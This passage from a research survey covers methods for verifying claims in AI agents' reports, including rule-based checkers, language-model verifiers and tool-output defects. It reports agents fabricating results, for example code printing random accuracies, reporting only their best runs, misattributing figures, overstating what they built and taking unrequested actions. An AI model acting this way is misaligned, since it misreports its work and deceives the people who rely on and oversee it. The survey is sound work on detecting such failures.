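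Low coverage also makes it risky to rank agents by the share of their numbers that the checker certifies. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by the agent on GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The team attributes the gap to how the agents report numbers, not to how readable their files are, because the checker had certified 50% of the labelled traceable numbers from the GPT-5.6 Sol agent and 49% of those from the rest. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the sampling aimed to take about 40% of the labelled numbers from the certified group, whatever that group's real share of a paper, which pulls the two percentages together. For the agent on Claude Opus 5.5, 99% of reported values appear somewhere in its result files, yet the checker certified only 14%. Misattribution and the way the agent names its results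 could each explain part of that shortfall, and separating the two would require more hand-labelled numbers from that agent.

### Earlier checks that need no record

Rule-based checks of reported numbers are older than research agents. The best-known is statcheck, a program that checks p-values in psychology papers. These papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data lies behind it) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate the p-value and compare it with the printed one. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used it on more than 250,000 results in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*.

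statcheck converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association. It then recalculates each p-value and marks any mismatch as an inconsistency. If the error changes whether the result counts as statistically significant, it marks a *gross* inconsistency. About half of the articles with such results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross one.

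The check must also allow for rounding. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. Recalculating from exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict the paper. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from a value as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Like the claim-to-evidence checker, statcheck covers only part of a paper. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier manual search of 49 articles, it found 67.5% of the results. Most of the ones it missed were in tables or had an extra figure between the test statistic and the p-value. It also raises some false alarms, for example when researchers have correctly adjusted a p-value for multiple tests.

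The GRIM test, published by Brown and Heathers in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible for the given sample size. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.45 is possible, but 3.47 is not.

Both methods compare a paper only with itself, so they work when no one has kept the data. For the same reason, they can't detect most misattribution. If an agent reports the baseline's accuracy as that of its own method, the number is still a possible value, and the arithmetic in the paper may still add up.

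### Figures with official labels

Much of the difficulty so far comes from guessing what a recorded number describes. This is easier with company accounts, because companies that file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tag each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit in a format called XBRL. A checker can look up "research and development, fiscal 2025, US dollars" directly instead of counting shared words.

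*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that uses these tags to check answers to financial questions. In one example, an agent must give Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025, with the total removed from the evidence. The program finds the two filed components, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. It takes the formula from the filing's record of how its lines add up, calculates $62,151 million, and compares that with the agent's answer. It would reject $57,467 million, the answer an agent would get by using the previous year's column. If the program can't find a required fact or a documented formula, it abstains.

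Recalculation can check a total that the agent worked out while writing and never saved, which the claim-to-evidence checker can't trace. But it is only partly rule-based, because a language model first interprets the question and proposes the metric, period and formula, which the program then checks against the filing. Some correct answers failed because this step went wrong. In one case, the program compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026.

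Hall and colleagues tested the program on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it accepted no wrong answers. On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model judging the same answers accepted 87 wrong ones. The program also rejected 63 correct answers. These 600 questions suit the program unusually well because the team built them from the same calculation records that it reads. It abstained on less than 3% of them, compared with 18% to 51% of the questions in the other two sets. Some of the perfect scores also rest on little evidence. For example, GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong, so the program was tested on very few wrong answers.

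The choice of tolerance can determine whether a correctly rounded number passes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues base the tolerance on the digits in the report, while Hall and colleagues base it on the digits in the filing. An answer of "$62.2 billion" is a fair rounding of $62,151 million, but the second rule as written would reject it because it is off by $49 million and the allowance is half a million. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline*, the documentation for a checker that users start with a button below an agent's answer, describes a third rule, which allows a difference of 0.01% of the filed value or 0.005, whichever is larger. Under that rule, a ratio of 1.77 reported as 1.8 would count as a mismatch.

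Investment memos contain looser claims than a single calculated answer. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, checked 77,272 claims from 1,440 memos against the official documents that the agents had received. Before their program compares a claim with a piece of evidence, it checks that the two agree on company, period, metric, unit, scope and accounting basis. If they differ on any of these, the program has found the wrong evidence and does not treat the claim as false. It marks a claim *refuted* only when properly aligned evidence contradicts it, and *unverified* when it cannot settle the claim. It refuted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each agent's claims and left between 5% and 11% unverified, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

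People who reviewed 200 of the refuted claims agreed with the program on 188. The program also caught false statements that contain no number. The agent on GPT-5.5 wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. In a memo on Home Depot, it listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. A program that only traces printed numbers would miss such a statement. Luo and colleagues also report that the program made errors when its rules matched an accurate claim to the wrong evidence, such as a quarterly figure to a full-year one.

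Reports also quote figures from other publications. A checker limited to the agent's own result files would mark such a figure untraced even if the agent had copied it perfectly. It would need to search the cited publication, and only that publication. Hall and colleagues impose the same restriction on filings, so that a figure from one company's accounts can't support a claim about another's.

Checking against the original document also changes which errors a verifier can find. Agentic FinSearch compares the agent's answer with the SEC filing and does not use the agent's tool calls. If a tool returned the wrong revenue figure and the agent copied it, this check could still find the error, provided the filing was available. However, it would also pass a correct figure that has no support in the agent's own record. The check currently covers three accounting formulas and one year's filing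 each for Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. Claims about any other company or period get the verdict "Skipped".

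## Using a second language model as the verifier

The rule-based checker leaves most traceable numbers uncertified because it only counts shared words. A language model can often recognise that a sentence and a terse file entry describe the same result, and it can judge claims that contain no number. Its performance depends on the procedure as well as the model. In one test described below, the same model caught 60% of unsupported claims when asked an open question and 87% when given a more structured procedure.

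### One claim at a time or the whole report

A verifier can give one verdict on a whole report or judge each claim separately. FActScore, an earlier fact-checking method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, breaks a long text into "atomic" claims and checks each against a chosen source of knowledge. Yang and colleagues cite it as a precedent for claim-level checking, but add that evidence about an agent's work must also concern the right object, conditions and version.

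A verifier that judges a whole paper may examine only a few of its numbers. The GPT-6 Astra judge in *Into the Unknown* had about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers to recorded results. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their rule-based checker contained 14,577 eligible numbers, or about 147 each. The judge failed the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 on only 14% of these criteria, compared with 39% to 58% for the agents that never passed the integrity check. Yet the checker certified about as few of that agent's numbers as it did for the weaker agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent's headline figures are mostly right but many of its other figures are wrong.

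Judging claims separately takes more model calls, and it can miss problems that no single claim reveals, such as the selective reporting in InnovationEval.

### Three entries for each number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with their rule-based checker on the numbers they had labelled by hand. For each number, they gave the model the annotators' labelling guide, the surrounding text, and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and asked it to choose one of the annotators' four labels: traceable, wrong source, not found, or not a claim. Each number went into a separate call, and the model could not open any files or see the human labels or the checker's verdicts.

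The main comparison covers the 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 of 94 (97%) | 11 of 35 |
| Rule-based checker | 51 of 94 (54%) | 6 of 35 |
| Both accept | 51 of 94 (54%) | 1 of 35 |

The model is weak at catching misattributed numbers. Across all 211 labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so the model caught 28 of the 47 misattributed numbers (60%) and all 6 absent ones. Misattributed numbers are harder to catch in this set-up because the model receives entries that contain the reported value. In the bicycle-hire example, it would receive the South's 13.9 minutes with a sentence about the North and have to detect that the region was wrong.

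The checker accepted fewer errors than Opus 5.5 but raised more false alarms, so the better verifier depends on the purpose. If every uncertified number counts as a flag, the checker caught 87% of the unsupported numbers and wrongly flagged 51% of the traceable ones, while Opus 5.5 caught 64% and wrongly flagged about 5%. Someone who needs a set of numbers to rely on without further checking would choose the checker, but someone with little time to review flags might prefer Opus 5.5.

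The two methods also make different mistakes. The model accepted every traceable number that the checker had certified and rejected five of the checker's six errors. When both had to accept a number, 51 of the 52 that passed were traceable, an improvement on the checker alone. The model also accepted 50 numbers that the checker had not certified, but only 40 of them were traceable, so a person would still need to review that group.

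On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.64 against the human labels for whether a number was traceable. The two annotators scored 0.96 against each other on the smaller set that both had labelled, but they could open other files when the three entries were not enough, and the model could not. The labels are not entirely independent of Claude, because the four corrections mentioned earlier followed a review in which the team used Claude to check labels against the written rules. This probably made little difference, since the second annotator had already chosen the same four labels independently.

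### Finding the evidence in a long record

A model that checks a number against three entries depends on the search that selected them. Giving it the whole record avoids that problem but may make the relevant passage harder to find. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, faced this choice with agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The record of each run includes a screenshot for every step, and there can be dozens or hundreds of steps. A verifier that looks only at the last few screenshots may miss a page the agent read earlier.

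The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria for the task. A model then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant to each. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots before scoring the run. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure took 65 model calls.

The Universal Verifier also scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text actions alone and then with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that sees the screenshots may use them to support a claim the agent made without any basis. The first score is based only on the agent's own actions, so a difference between the two scores indicates that the agent may have invented something. Where a screenshot conflicts with the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.

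One error the verifier caught was a wrong figure. A user had asked an agent to research an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and report its main uses and notable performance comparisons. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% in CIDEr, a score for caption quality, but wrote "+6.2%" in its final answer. Both figures are plausible, so a reader could not have spotted the error without checking the abstract. The verifier could compare them because the record contained a screenshot of that page.

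People miss such errors too. Rosset and colleagues asked outside annotators to judge 106 runs, first unaided and then after seeing the verifier's reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether a task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but one described a real oversight. This annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at some UPS parcel locations because the services sounded normal for UPS, then found that none of them appeared in any screenshot.

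The Universal Verifier was tested on judging whether whole runs succeeded, not on checking individual claims. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, it accepted 1% of the failed runs and rejected 32% of the successful ones. On the 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failed runs and rejected 31% of the successful ones. An older verifier called WebVoyager, which puts up to 30 screenshots into one prompt, accepted 45% of the failed runs in the first set and 60% in the second.

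Most of the Universal Verifier's drop in false acceptances compared with WebVoyager came from its newer model, GPT-5.2, although Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage to its design. When they ran WebVoyager on GPT-5.2 as well, it accepted 10% and 28% of the failed runs. However, it also became stricter with successful runs and rejected 44% of them on the in-house set. On that set, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failed runs and rejected fewer successful ones, which supports the claim that selecting screenshots by criterion helps.

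### An open question or a list of errors

The clearest evidence that it helps to tell a verifier what to look for comes from Yang and colleagues' test of FaithDetector, which checks coding agents' reports. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and looks for the team's four categories of error, including overstated success and misattributed evidence. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons.

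For comparison, the team gave the same model the same reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could read and search the records, but it received no list of errors or required answer format. Neither version had access to what happened after the report, such as a user's complaint or the agent's admission of a mistake. The test covered 2,356 hand-labelled claims in 409 reports.

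| Measure | FaithDetector | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.24% | 4.17% |

These rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed 63 of them, compared with 195 for the open question. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, so greater strictness cannot explain the improvement.

The list of errors may not explain all of the improvement. FaithDetector had to judge each claim, while the model given the open question only had to name the problems it noticed. Yang and colleagues counted every claim that model did not mention as accepted, including any it may never have considered. They acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the list. Testing a third version that judged every claim without a list would help separate the effect of the list from the effect of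 judging each claim.

FaithDetector flagged one report in which the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded another page only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. When asked the open question, the model found no clear problem in the agent's summary of the work. Both features let a user reach more entries, so a verifier could easily accept the description as close enough.

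One of FaithDetector's false alarms is debatable. An agent reported that `npm install`, the command that installs the packages a JavaScript project needs, generated `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file did not exist before the command ran successfully in the same folder. The command normally creates this file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file was there. A reader who wants direct evidence for every statement might agree with FaithDetector.

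These results and the list of errors come from coding reports, and few of the errors were wrong quantities. The 87% catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar verifier would find a wrong number in a research report. It also covers only the claims that the team had extracted and could label with confidence. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

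A verifier can also work from a list of what the task required instead of a list of known errors. The Universal Verifier does this, and Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better criteria alone produced about half of its gains in agreement with people. In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. The team fixed this by having the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the run. The model also added requirements the user had never stated, such as ticket information when the user had asked only for a concert and some songs by the performers.

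Any list of criteria written beforehand will leave something out. In one run, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart, which no criterion covered. The Universal Verifier therefore makes a separate pass over each run to look for actions that nobody requested. A verifier of research reports could likewise use a list for common errors and an open-ended question for the rest.

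### Reading the code or running it

A verifier that only compares a paper with its logs can miss results that did not come from a real experiment. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes such results in Agent Laboratory, a system that carries out machine-learning projects and writes them up. When the system's code fails, an automatic repair step tries to fix it. Sometimes the repaired code runs no experiment and prints realistic output, with an accuracy generated from random values. A paper that reports this accuracy agrees with its log, and running the code again would produce similar output, so a verifier has to read the code to find the problem.

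Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, describe a verifier that can both read and run code. It uses a coding agent, a language model that can open files and execute commands, to check AI-written papers in four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, along with the figures. It leaves out settings, such as the number of training steps, and results that it has already listed.
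2. **Analyse without running anything.** The agent compares each claim with the code, data and saved logs. Some claims get a verdict at this point.
3. **Run the code.** If the files do not settle a claim but the code looks usable, the agent runs the relevant experiment.
4. **Give a verdict.** A claim can be verified, contradicted in one of three ways, or impossible to verify because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient.

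The three kinds of contradiction are *data fabrication*, when the paper and the code use different data; *experiment fabrication*, when the code carries out a different procedure from the one described; and *result fabrication*, when the reported value differs from the recorded or reproduced one. If a claim fits more than one kind, it gets the label for the one earliest in the workflow. Missing code alone does not count as fabrication. FabScore uses "fabrication" more broadly than this report does, so a real result copied from the wrong run counts as result fabrication even though no one invented the number.

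Two of its findings show why a verifier should read the code as well as the results. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials that reached the goal, but its evaluation script generated the figure by adding random noise to a base rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful trials. Another paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its saved results gave 2.2. A verifier that read only the result files could catch the second error but would probably accept the first.

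Running the code seems to have exposed few of the false results. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the 206 cases of result fabrication in 144 papers by cause. It attributed 85.9% of them to a conflict with stored logs or other files and only 10.2%, about 21 cases, to a conflict with a new run. Among the 1,174 cases of experiment fabrication, the most common cause was the use of a simulated or hard-coded value in place of part of the experiment, and this is visible in the code. Running code may still help confirm correct results. Even though it could run code, FabScore could not verify or refute 28.8% of the 6,978 claims, partly because some experiments take too long to repeat.

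To measure FabScore's accuracy, six people with AI research experience reviewed the claims it had flagged in 30 papers. Two of them examined each flag and then agreed on a verdict. They did this for two versions of the system, one using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the other OpenAI's Codex.

| Measure | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 144 | 337 |
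| Confirmed by the reviewers | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
| Correct type, among those confirmed | 119 (83.8%) | 249 (92.2%) |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for their main study because 98.6% of its flags were right. That figure doesn't measure how many false claims it caught, because the reviewers looked only at flagged claims. Finding every false claim in a paper by hand would have taken too long. The Codex figures suggest that Claude Code missed many. If the two versions extracted the same claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 that the reviewers confirmed as fabrications, and it caught at most 53% of the fabrications in these papers. Codex found more but was too quick to flag claims with little evidence either way, which accounts for 54 of its 88 disagreements with the reviewers.

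In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, GPT-5 inspected 46 runs for cheating, and the developers then reviewed the results by hand. Every run that GPT-5 marked as suspicious did involve cheating, but the developers acknowledge that GPT-5 may have missed other cases.

A verifier that reads only the paper misses far more. Chen and colleagues examined AI-written reviews for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. FabScore had flagged 1,027 claims in 38 papers, and the AI reviews raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%). Of the 49 reviews that mentioned any of these problems, 63.3% cited contradictions within the paper and 4.1% cited a mismatch with the code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers because some of FabScore's flags may be wrong, but it still shows that little of what FabScore flagged is apparent from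 a paper's text.

Human investigators have also found the problems in such papers hard to spot. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and another automated research system, AI Scientist v2. Both systems made up results when experiments did not go as expected, and both ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing to track down" this behaviour. Rerunning the code might well reproduce the selected result without revealing the runs the agent left out. Shah's team wants research systems to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported, which would give a verifier a record of those runs.

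### The same company's model or another's

A developer can use the same model as agent and verifier, but the verifier may then favour the agent's work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models recognised their own writing and preferred it. They regraded 30 *Into the Unknown* papers with Claude Opus 5.5, partly to test whether this preference affects integrity checks. The table gives the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

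| Developer of the agent's model | Papers | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus 5.5 failed papers less often than GPT-6 Astra did in all three groups, and the difference was largest for papers by Anthropic's models. That fits a judge favouring its own company's agents, but the variation between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of favouring OpenAI's agents in this comparison, since it failed them more often than Opus 5.5 did. The two judges ran in different software with different access to files, so the choice of model may not explain all of the difference.

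The judges gave the same verdict on 82.3% of criteria and agreed on whether a paper passed the integrity check in 22 of 30 cases. Nobody has checked which judge was right when they disagreed. A second company's model can therefore identify papers that need a closer look, but its verdicts are not necessarily more accurate when they are stricter or more lenient.

A verifier from another company also needs to be good enough to find the errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song in which a different model could find errors that a reviewer using the same model missed. The reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence in that study. Neither ability nor independence helps much if the evidence itself is misleading, as it was in Jeffries' archive test, where all three verifier models accepted the false document count.

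## Errors already present in the tool output

If a tool returns a wrong figure and the research agent copies it accurately, a verifier that compares the report with the tool outputs cannot catch the error, however capable it is. The same applies when the "tool" is another agent that passes on a wrong summary. Experiments from 2026 measured how often agents and verifiers accept wrong or incomplete outputs, and what extra information stops them from doing so.

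### What a comparison cannot reveal

Suppose that a claim could be true or false, and that the tool would return exactly the same output either way. The agent reads the output and writes the claim. The verifier then receives the same report and the same output in both cases, and nothing in them shows which case it is dealing with. A language model may give different verdicts on repeated trials, but its chance of flagging the claim has to be the same:

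```
P(flag | claim false, same output) = P(flag | claim true, same output)
```

For claims like this, a verifier's catch rate equals its false-alarm rate when both are measured against the truth. Making the verifier stricter raises both rates equally. Sanayei and colleagues score verifiers by the difference between the two rates, which here is zero at any level of strictness.

In the bicycle-hire example from the first section, the database that had lost every hire longer than an hour returned the same row as a complete database with a true median of 11.4 minutes would have. Someone would need further information to find the error, and it could take several forms:

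- *An implausible value.* If the output also listed the longest hire, and it was just under 60 minutes in both regions, a reader might suspect a cut-off.
- *A second source.* The operator of the scheme may have published its own figures.
- *Recomputation.* Someone could recalculate the median from the bicycles' own logs. Recalculating it from the same database would only give 11.4 again.
- *A stated limit.* The tool could print a note that hires over an hour are missing.

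Protecting tool output from tampering does not help with errors already in it. Jeffries notes that in NabaOS, a system that checks an agent's claims against signed receipts from its tools, a receipt stays valid even when the data behind it is wrong. Logs that omit or alter what happened are a separate problem.

### A search that matched 4,772 documents and listed 20

The false document count in Jeffries' test came from an AI research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which searches an archive of 17,807 digitized documents. When a user asks about a year, the agent calls a date-search tool that fetches at most 20 documents. The tool passes them to a *formatter*, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. The formatter counted only the documents it received, so for 1920 it printed "Found 20 document(s)" instead of the true total of 4,772.

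Neither the agent nor the verifier can see the database or the code that sets the cap, so the agent reports 20 documents for the whole archive and the verifier accepts the answer. A stricter verifier could reject any such total based on a search listing, but then it would also reject the correct total for a year that really has 20 documents.

The only clue was a pattern across outputs. For 90 of the years it covers, the archive holds more documents than the tool can fetch, so the tool would report 20 for each of those years. Someone comparing many searches might suspect a cap, but a verifier that checks one answer against one output cannot see the pattern.

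Jeffries found three other kinds of defect in the same system:

- *Scope.* A tool that looks for a word within a document read only the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it still printed "Searched the FULL text". In one transcript, the word first appeared at character 1,000,072.
- *Uncertainty.* The same tool estimated a page number from how far through the text a word appeared, then printed the estimate as an exact page. A code review caught this defect before release, and Jeffries recreated it for his experiment.
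- *Provenance.* The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and the output did not label which kind of number it was giving. All but two of the document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent once cited a document number as a scan, which produced a working reference to the wrong item.

### Adding the missing information

Jeffries then tested whether better wording would prevent these errors. He built 40 cases, ten for each kind of defect, and wrote two versions of the tool output for each case, one with the incomplete wording and one with the missing information added. For the 1920 search, the fuller version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered every case five times with each version, for 1,200 runs in total. He used eight of the cases to refine the grading instructions,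 so the main agent results cover the other 32.

To test the verifiers, he wrote one false answer for each of the 40 cases and asked the same three models whether the tool output supported it, once with each version of the output.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: incomplete wording | Full wording | Verifiers accepting the false answer: incomplete wording | Full wording |
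|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That the page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which kind of identifier a number was | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

In the first three rows, verifiers accepted 90 of 90 false answers with the incomplete wording and 0 of 90 with the full wording. The models and the answers were the same, so the change in wording must have caused the change in verdicts.

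The agents' rate for document counts starts lower because the grading rules allow an agent to write that the search *returned* 20 documents, which is true. Some of the remaining page-number errors came from agents reporting a number as certain when the tool had calculated it from an estimate. The fuller output labelled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, but the same line also gave a page number within the archive, 149, which the tool had calculated from that estimate.

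The exception was the identifier cases, in which the user asked for a scan number but the tool output contained only a document number and a link to the archive. Only 7 of the agents' 120 answers with the full wording correctly said that the output contained no scan number. Most presented the document number as a scan number.

The argument about identical outputs does not explain these errors, because both wordings gave a careful verifier enough to reject the claim that 1064 was a scan. Even the incomplete wording introduced the number as "Document [1064]", and the verifiers did reject 12 of the 30 false answers. The full wording only changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]". Agents and verifiers often failed to check what kind of number they were looking at, which is much the same mistake they make when they accept a misattributed figure.

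The size of the repair may also matter. In Jeffries's printed examples for search scope and page estimates, the full wording also contains instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent. The printed part of the document-count example adds only facts, and the identifier example adds only the new tag. Jeffries acknowledges that his experiment does not separate the effects of the added facts and the added instructions. He concludes that software should enforce identifier types, because clearer labels did so little. In the archive, for example, a tool could refuse a document number where it expects a scan number.

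### Asking whether the answer is correct

Jeffries wrote the false answers in that test, but verifiers accepted false answers written by agents almost as often. With the incomplete wording, they accepted 92% to 95% of the agents' unsupported answers for the first three kinds of defect, and 50% for identifiers.

One possible explanation is that Jeffries had asked the verifiers only whether the output *supported* the answer, so they could properly ignore everything else. To test this, he took 46 of the agents' false answers about search scope and document counts and varied both the question and the evidence. Two models from companies other than the agent's judged each answer, giving 92 verdicts for each combination of question and evidence.

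| Question | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 (96%) | 56 of 92 (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 (98%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |

Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct made no difference when they had no new information to judge it by. When they were given the facts but still asked whether the answer was supported, they accepted most of the false answers. Making both changes eliminated false acceptances. A developer who gives a verifier a second source should therefore also change its instructions to ask about correctness. Otherwise, the verifier may read the contradicting fact and still pass the claim.

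Every answer in this test was false, so the test gives no false-alarm rate, and a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored 0%. Jeffries also selected the cases because the tools were known to mislead in them, and all of them came from one archive whose system he had audited himself. His rates therefore describe what happens when an output leaves out something important, but don't estimate how often this occurs. The agents also had to answer from a single output, whereas an agent in the real system could search again.

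The missing facts are often in the tool's code, so a developer can look for them there. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare the text each formatter prints with what the code did. On an old copy of the archive system, Codex and Claude Code each found both defects that were still present, and together they reported twelve more instances. One was a search tool that retrieved five results and showed the model three. Jeffries already knew his own system's defects when he wrote the prompt, so its success there is weak evidence. An agent using the prompt also found a defect in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, where a tool reported a message as not found if it was outside the recent history the tool had searched. A project maintainer has since merged the fix.

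### Plausible values and visible errors

In Jeffries' cases, the tool worked correctly and only the description of the result was misleading. Other researchers have changed the result itself, and mostly tested whether agents notice the error. A separate verifier reading the same output would have the same evidence as the agent.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a travel-booking service and a share-trading interface. Kraishan set up most of the 1,920 runs to include one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, the tool returned output in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an entry missing.

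Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates their ability to spot wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. A language model classified the agents' replies, and its labels matched a person's in 85.9% of the cases that both labeled.

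The agents could sometimes have recognised a wrong value from other information in the run. For example, a fuel level might exceed the tank's capacity, or a list might be shorter than it had been a moment earlier. Telling two of the models to check every result did not help; they noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than similar non-reasoning models, although this comparison rests on only three pairs of models.

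A separate verifier may have an advantage in catching these errors. Kraishan cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did help models detect silent tool errors. Those models were asked to judge a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem while doing another task. A verifier's job is closer to that of the models in Sun's study, but neither study tested verifiers of finished reports.

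### Stale data

Out-of-date data is particularly hard to catch because it was once correct. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records an agent's run and repeats it with one tool response changed. A developer can apply a fix and rerun the agent with the same fault to see whether the fix works. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults, and each configuration passed between 77 and 105.

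Together, the five agents passed 92% of scenarios in which a tool failed visibly, such as by timing out or refusing access. They passed 47.5% of scenarios in which the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data with no error. Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on the weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. On stale data, it passed 3 or 4 of 10 with every fix, including all of them combined. The program repeats a call only after an error, and stale data doesn't produce one.

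In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned 1,210,569,573, the figure from the 2011 census. Three of the five agents gave it as the latest figure, and the other two gave about 1.43 billion, the figure for 2024. A verifier that only checked whether the number appeared in the tool output would accept the 2011 figure. But the output also included the year, so a verifier that compared it with the user's request for the current population could reject the answer. If the tool had left out the year, the verifier would have needed another source or its own knowledge of India's population to catch the error.

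If a research agent notices that a tool output has an old date and supplies a newer figure from memory, a verifier limited to the tool outputs will find the newer figure unsupported, even though it is the better answer.

Each fault had ten scenarios, so a change of one pass means little. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. Their explanation for the failed fixes is still convincing, since none of the fixes checked how old the data was. They suggest checking timestamps or setting a rule for how recent a source must be.

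### Recomputing a wrong result

Some wrong tool results are easy to expose because the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two models 31 mathematics problems and calculation tools, and secretly altered at most one tool result per run. With no required check, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

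When the software made the agent reconsider its answer before submitting it, both models got every altered problem right. For example, a tool gave the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 as 88/5. The agent calculated 16 and repeated the call, which then returned 16. In another run, a tool returned only one solution, 8, to the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0. The agent expected two solutions because the equation was quadratic, so it factored the equation and found the missing solution, 3.

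Making the check optional was much less effective. Agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, or use a tool that tested it by a different method, but accuracy stayed at about 80% to 85%. They used the reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the testing tool in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of the 26 runs where agents used a check, though they may have asked for one mainly when the error was already easy to see.

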